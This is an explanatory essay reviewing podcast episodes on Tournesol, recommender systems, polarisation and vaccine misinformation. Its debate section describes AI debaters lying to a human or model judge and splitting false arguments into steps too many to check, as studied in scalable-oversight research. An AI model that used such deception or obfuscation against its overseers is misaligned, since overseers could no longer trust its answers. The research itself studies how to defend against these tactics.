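By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user. The project also has a browser extension that puts its recommendations on YouTube's home page. In May 2026 the extension had 1,707 users on Firefox. On Chrome, it had more than 4,000 users in April according to ChromeBoard's *Tournesol Extension*, and about 3,000 in June according to ExtScope's page of the same name. People upload around 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so if the videos compared on Tournesol average 15 minutes, together they equal what people upload in about 18 minutes. Tournesol doesn't need to rate everything, since most uploads will never have a large audience, but its coverage is still very thin.

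The contributors also chose themselves. VentureBeat warned that people with a cause are more likely to sign up, that others may never hear of the project, and that voters often reward what they already agree with. Hoang accepted these problems but argued that crowdsourcing was still a sensible replacement for a system built around advertising. He said the team was exploring ways to give experts more weight and to boost under-represented groups. Boosting only helps if a group already has enough contributors, because tripling the votes of a group of three mostly triples the influence of those three people.

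Security makes this harder, because the platform also has to check that contributors are real people. The trusted email domains include those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders, and the white paper acknowledges that the email rule excludes most potential contributors. Vouching lets more people in, but it still has to start with someone who has an approved address.

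A comment on *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a forum post from soon after the launch, raised the problem of trolls and careless raters and suggested letting users dispute each other's ratings. Hoang replied that the algorithms were not final and that Tournesol could ask people who claimed the highest confidence to explain themselves. In the post, he also wrote that he believed YouTube's algorithm was likely to become an AGI within about ten years. One commenter answered that a company trying to build AGI would do so long before then, which looks like the better prediction so far. The post also made a more modest case for Tournesol. Even if YouTube ignored the scores, researchers could use the data to test methods for learning human values, a use that depends less on having a representative crowd.

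Growth remains the main difficulty. Hoang told VentureBeat that lack of data was by far the biggest limitation, and that persuading large companies to use the scores would be a huge challenge. The forum user alenoach later wrote that Tournesol had some audience but seemed to struggle to expand, despite fairly mature software. In late 2025, Tournesol was still appealing on its extension's page for "a very large panel of citizens".

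### Checking answers through debate

Comparisons only help if people can tell which option is better. RB11 discussed *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a method for cases where they can't. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

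Suppose an AI claims that there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion, too many for a human judge to count. The AI must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If its total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong. Its opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the AI splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 30 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

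In theory, a judge who can only do quick checks could use a debate between perfect debaters to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. If the same judge checked a single AI's answers instead, they could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify. But the theory doesn't show whether real people judge well enough.

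Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only four or six pixels of each image. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. In a stricter version, the liar had to name its digit at the start.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change its story | Honest player wins, liar commits to one digit |
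|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These are strong results, because in the last column the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. However, neither player could lie about a pixel's colour, whereas debaters using words can make things up. The players also knew more than the judge but were no cleverer, and the researchers acknowledged that they were using extra knowledge as a substitute for greater intelligence. They also worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear or fail to follow a technical debate.

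Later experiments used language models. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about texts that the judges couldn't read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used models as judges. These judges did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information, which is the harder case and the one that matters most if AI systems come to reason better than people.

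By 2025 researchers were also working on a weakness in the theory, which is that a liar can split a false argument into so many steps that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) had the opponent put a probability on each step. They proved that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than the liar, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Real arguments may not meet that condition.

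Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to learn by playing against copies of themselves, as the best game-playing programs do. The hosts had discussed one of these programs, DeepMind's MuZero (2019), in RB7. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games without being given the rules, by learning to predict rewards, good moves and likely results. People still had to define winning, which is easy in chess and very hard for a recommender.

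### Checking the developers

RB16 was about checking the claims of companies that build AI. A developer may say that it protects users' data or has tested a model carefully, but outsiders usually can't confirm this. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ten ways to make such claims verifiable.

Four of them concern institutions: independent audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its flaws, payments to people who report bias or safety problems, and shared records of incidents. Three concern software: audit trails of how developers built and tested a system, better privacy tools, and better methods for understanding why a model produces its outputs. The remaining three are secure chips for AI, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding so that academics can afford to test companies' claims.

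Several of these work much better together. For example, an auditor learns little from a training log that the developer could have edited, but secure hardware could make such edits detectable. Most also need the developer's cooperation, so they are more useful for helping an honest company convince outsiders than for catching one that refuses inspection.

For RB13, the hosts read Papernot's 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning. Papernot applied long-standing principles of secure computer design to systems that learn from data. He wanted these systems to reject inputs they can't handle safely and to keep reliable records of attacks, so engineers could find out how often they happen.

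In RB6 the hosts asked whether autonomous weapons can be safe. They paired a chapter by Kott and Stump with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that hunt down individual people. Kott and Stump, two US Army researchers, expected networks of intelligent machines to fight alongside soldiers. In the show notes the hosts also linked to their wiki page on robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable even when some of the data is bad, as it may be when an enemy has every reason to supply false data.

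## Episodes on recommendation, polarisation and misinformation

The hosts' case for urgency depends on how strongly social media changes the people who use it, and they devoted five episodes to that question. RB4 covered a measurement problem. A company can test a change to its website within a week, but users may take months to change their habits in response.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

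Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied this problem at Google in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015). People who keep seeing poor ads beside their search results learn to ignore ads, while people who see good ones become more willing to click. A short test that shows two groups different versions of a page misses this effect. Suppose Google doubles the number of ads and clicks rise from 10 to 14 per 100 searches. If users gradually become 35% less willing to click, the number falls to about 9, and the change loses money even though it looked profitable at first.

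Running the test longer doesn't isolate the learning, because the direct effect of the extra ads also drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the site. The researchers solved this by showing both groups the same page again after the test, as they explained in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). Any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw during the test. In the example, people who had seen the normal page would click 10 times per 100 searches, and those who had seen the crowded one only 6.5 times.

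This gives an answer only at the end. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed page B each day to a new random sample of users who normally saw page A. These users saw the same page as the long-term B users but had different histories. Users' willingness to click approached its new level roughly exponentially, so if half of the change takes six weeks, only about a fifth happens in the first two.

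The quality of the ads, including the pages they led to, explained most of the learning. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers reported that both users and the business benefited. A later experiment had similar results. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied how many ads almost 35 million listeners heard on the music service Pandora. After 21 months, listeners' sensitivity to the number of ads was three times what a one-month test would have found.

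The Google method has practical limits. It tracks browser cookies rather than people, and each study lasts about three months, so the researchers had few data points to build a model from. They also found it much harder to predict the effects of changes to the page's design.

A bigger limit for the hosts' purposes is that the method only measures how habits change. Annoying ads made users click less, so Google's interests happened to coincide with theirs. If a video site made people dependent on it, they would use it more, and the company could take the same measurements as good news. Robustly Beneficial's show notes for RB4 link to wiki pages on mental health and YouTube, where this difference between the company's interests and its users' matters most.

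### Paying people to follow the other side

Many people blame political polarisation on "echo chambers", in which users mostly see opinions they already hold. In RB18, the hosts discussed Bail, Argyle and colleagues' *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), which tested the obvious remedy of showing users other opinions.

The researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered some of them, chosen at random, $11 to follow an automated account for a month. They told participants that the account would retweet 24 messages a day, but not that these would come from politicians, commentators and organisations with opposing political views. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages and identifying an animal whose picture the account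 had posted and then deleted.

Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative, on a seven-point scale, than those who didn't. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. For Republicans who answered all the questions about the messages correctly, the estimated shift was 0.60 points, but only 53 did so. The method produces this larger number by attributing the whole group's shift to the few who fully complied, so it isn't separate evidence of a large effect.

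A month of messages from opposing politicians is also a harsh test of the remedy. Bail and colleagues noted that politicians are more polarised than ordinary voters, and that participants might have ignored the messages if they hadn't been paid. They couldn't rule out that Republicans reacted to seeing more political content of any kind, not to the opposing views. Their result is a good reason not to fill people's feeds with messages from opponents, but it is weak evidence about the effect of hearing a different view from a neighbour.

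### Vaccines on Facebook

RB10 was about deliberate manipulation. The hosts started from a video series by Destin Sandlin, the American engineer who runs the channel SmarterEveryDay, and also discussed the beginning of the pandemic. Manipulation can involve fake accounts and false stories, but accurate stories can mislead too, as Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi pointed out in *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (2020). For example, if a child dies a few months after a vaccination, a video about the death may contain no false statement and still persuade parents that the vaccine was to blame.

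In RB20, the hosts discussed a map of the vaccine debate. The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues had examined more than 1,000 Facebook pages with about 100 million followers, labelled each page as for vaccines, against them or undecided, and recorded which pages linked to which. Vaccine opponents had fewer followers but more pages, with many links to undecided ones such as parents' groups, while health authorities mostly linked to one another. Johnson had expected nearly the reverse, with health authorities at the centre of the map and their opponents at the edges, according to Nadis's *Anti-Vaxxers' Social Networks are Ripe With People Susceptible to Their Misinformation*.

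The map is an imperfect guide to belief. A link means that one page follows another, perhaps to argue with it, and many of the undecided pages hardly mention vaccines.

Johnson's team also built a model of how the two sides recruit, which predicted that anti-vaccine views would dominate within a decade. The three hosts quoted this in their paper and added in brackets that it meant dominating "the public opinion landscape". Polls can test that reading. In the United States, 83% of adults called the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine safe in late 2025, down from 88% in August 2022, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Study finds declining perception of safety of Covid-19, flu and MMR vaccines*. At that pace, the share would take more than 20 years to fall to 50%.

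In a May 2026 poll, the health research organisation KFF (2026) asked about four false claims, such as that the measles vaccine causes autism. Only 8% of adults thought all four were probably or definitely true, and 55% rejected all four. The forecast looks far too pessimistic for American opinion, although the trend matches its direction. Even a small decline matters for measles, because stopping its spread requires about 95% of people to be immune.

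Facebook has also intervened since the hosts recorded RB20. *Long-term resilience of online battle over vaccines and beyond* (Illari, Restrepo and Johnson, 2025) reports a follow-up of 1,356 pages to see how many still existed.

| View of vaccines | Pages in November 2019 | Gone by June 2025 | Links lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 501 | 33.5% | 52.3% |
| Neutral | 644 | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| For | 211 | 17.5% | 33.8% |

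They found that the map kept its shape despite these losses, and the opponents were still entangled with neutral pages. They concluded that more spending of the same kind would almost certainly change nothing. This conclusion is too strong, because they judged the shape largely by eye and couldn't compare it with what would have happened if Facebook had left the pages alone.

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, give better evidence that removal works less well than hoped. They compared activity after November 2020, when Facebook began a series of removals, with the levels projected from earlier trends. Posts in anti-vaccine groups fell to about a third of the expected number, but likes, comments and shares were 33% higher than expected. For anti-vaccine pages, the engagement estimate was too imprecise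 to show a rise or a fall. The researchers attribute the higher engagement to an audience that still wanted this material and found it in the places that remained.

If so, recommendations are only part of the explanation. KFF found that 37% of adults who use social media for health information at least weekly thought the autism claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 16% of those who never do. The link held after adjusting for age, education and party. But people who already distrust vaccines may be more likely to seek advice outside a doctor's office.

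Illari and colleagues would rather bring together small groups of people who hold different views but already have some connection. In their simulations of the Facebook network, this moved almost 90 anti-vaccine accounts to a neutral position in an average case. This approach is more promising than sending Republicans a month of messages from Democratic politicians, but so far its large effects have appeared only in simulations.

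### *The Social Dilemma* and the 70% figure

RB23 was about *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary in which former employees of technology companies warn about what they helped to build. With it the hosts read a survey of the ethics of recommender systems by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, who listed six areas of concern:

- harmful or inappropriate content
- invasions of privacy
- threats to users' autonomy and sense of who they are
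- opacity, when users can't tell why they see something
- unfair treatment of some groups
- effects on society, such as polarisation

They also criticised designers for thinking mostly about the person who receives a recommendation, since other people have to live with the results.

In the show notes, the hosts mentioned disagreements with the film but didn't list them. One appears in a paper Hoang wrote with two colleagues the same year, in which they complained that the film barely suggests how beneficial recommendation algorithms could be. They agreed that the algorithms have enormous influence, citing the figure that 70% of views on YouTube come from recommendations, which also appears in publicity for the book.

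The figure, which refers to watch time rather than views, comes from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who spoke on a panel at the CES technology show in January 2018. Tubefilter, in *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018), reported it as 70%, while CBS News, in *CES* (2018), reported "more than 75 percent".

Recommendations' share of watch time can differ a lot from their share of views. Suppose people watch 60 videos for 2 minutes each after searching for them, and 40 recommended videos for 7 minutes each. Recommendations then account for 70% of the time but only 40% of the views. In *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, Hoang (2020) estimated that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their reach would grow by about 70%. In this example, their reach measured in views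 would grow by 40%.

Even the correct version describes how people arrived at a video, not what they would have watched otherwise. Someone who clicks on their favourite channel on the home page might have searched for it a minute later. Most recommendations also have nothing to do with politics. In *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that only 3% to 8% of the recommendations it examined were news and politics, from across the political spectrum. The report still repeats that the algorithm drives 70% of views.

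### From watching to believing

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who appears in *The Social Dilemma*, tracked which videos the site recommended. In 2019 he noticed that, among videos about the Mueller report on Russian interference in American politics, the one recommended from the most channels came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. But other videos on the subject received more recommendations in total, as The Next Web (2019) reported.

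Around the same time, Manoel Horta Ribeiro of EPFL and his colleagues examined millions of comments and found that many people who commented on milder political channels later commented on far-right ones. This is evidence that people moved between these channels, but not that recommendations were the cause, since they may have followed links from other sites or looked for more of what they liked.

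In 2022 Muhsin Yesilada and Stephan Lewandowsky reviewed 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to extremist or other problematic content. Fourteen found that they do, two found that they don't, and seven had mixed results. The reviewers warned that researchers had little access to the real system and that their models of it might be wrong. For example, a program that clicks on recommendations from an empty account doesn't behave much like a person with ten years of viewing history.

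YouTube was also changing its recommendation system. In *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, posted in January 2019, the company said it had replaced views with measures of satisfaction, including surveys and likes, and would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules.

Later studies followed real users. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020 and found that the audience for extremist channels was small and mostly already resentful about race or gender. Many of these viewers subscribed to the channels or arrived from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the histories of real users and had them follow only recommendations. On average, the accounts watched less partisan material than the people did. Together,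 these results make it unlikely that YouTube routinely leads moderate viewers towards extremism, though they don't rule out serious harm to a few people or a stronger effect before 2019.

To learn whether recommendations affect beliefs, researchers have to change what people see and then ask them what they think. In four experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues did this with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. They gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions. But participants used the site only briefly, so the experiments could easily have missed an effect that builds up over years.

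Two field experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 volunteers install a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in their feeds for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers likened the size of this effect to about three years of ordinary change in American attitudes, but they didn't show that the effect lasted.

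In the other, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some questions, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched away from it did not become less conservative, probably because, the researchers found, the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

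So feeds can change some opinions, which supports a modest version of the hosts' premise. But both experiments were on X, where politics is far more prominent than in most people's YouTube recommendations, and the changes were small for any one person. Small changes across billions of users could still matter a great deal, perhaps in a close election. The experiments are much weaker evidence that whoever controls 70% of watch time controls anything like 70% of what people think.

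### Should a platform promote what is true or what is useful?

Hoang thought removing bad videos would never be enough. Critics call removal censorship, and Facebook had found that users posted the most extreme material the rules allowed, because posts just short of the limit spread best. Facebook responded by recommending a post less the closer it came to the limit, which reduced the incentive. But neither approach helps with what he called "mute news", important information that hardly anyone sees. He wanted platforms to look for excellent videos and recommend them heavily.

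Hoang thought excellent content had to be more than accurate. One of his examples compared a video that encourages people to buy local food with one that encourages them to eat less meat. Both may be accurate, but eating less meat usually cuts emissions far more. Ranking videos by accuracy alone would not favour the second. Hoang would also consider how well a video teaches, whether it holds people's attention and whether it might backfire.

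Hoang's best illustration is a video that he and 38 other French science YouTubers made in March 2020 to urge people to stay at home. It had about half a million views. Hoang estimated very roughly that it saved 10 lives, and that 10 million views might have saved hundreds. The estimate assumes that the video persuaded half of the careless viewers to be careful. If it persuaded one in twenty, the estimate would be about a tenth as large. Hoang warned readers that the result was very sensitive to such assumptions. The experiments on political opinion are a reason to choose cautious ones, although people may be easier to persuade about an immediate danger.

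Usefulness is also harder to judge than truth, because people who agree on every fact in a video can still disagree about whether ten million others need to see it. Hoang accepted that people would probably never fully agree on what is important and suggested voting, the approach he took with Tournesol.

A more awkward problem with promoting whatever works is that the most effective message may be harmful. The three hosts proposed that health agencies and platforms use the methods from RB12's clinical trials to find the most effective messages. They cited an experiment in which 65% of teenagers chose a healthy snack after reading about the social risks of obesity, compared with 55% after reading about the medical ones. A platform that optimised for healthy snacks would therefore tell teenagers that being fat makes them unpopular, which might harm some of them more than the snack would help.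 It would also have built a very good tool for changing people's behaviour, which a government or advertiser could use for worse purposes.

Hoang's plan let people searching on Tournesol decide how much weight to give reliability, importance and the other criteria. This made the system less paternalistic but also less powerful, because someone who distrusts vaccines is unlikely to go to a separate website and ask for more reliable videos about them.
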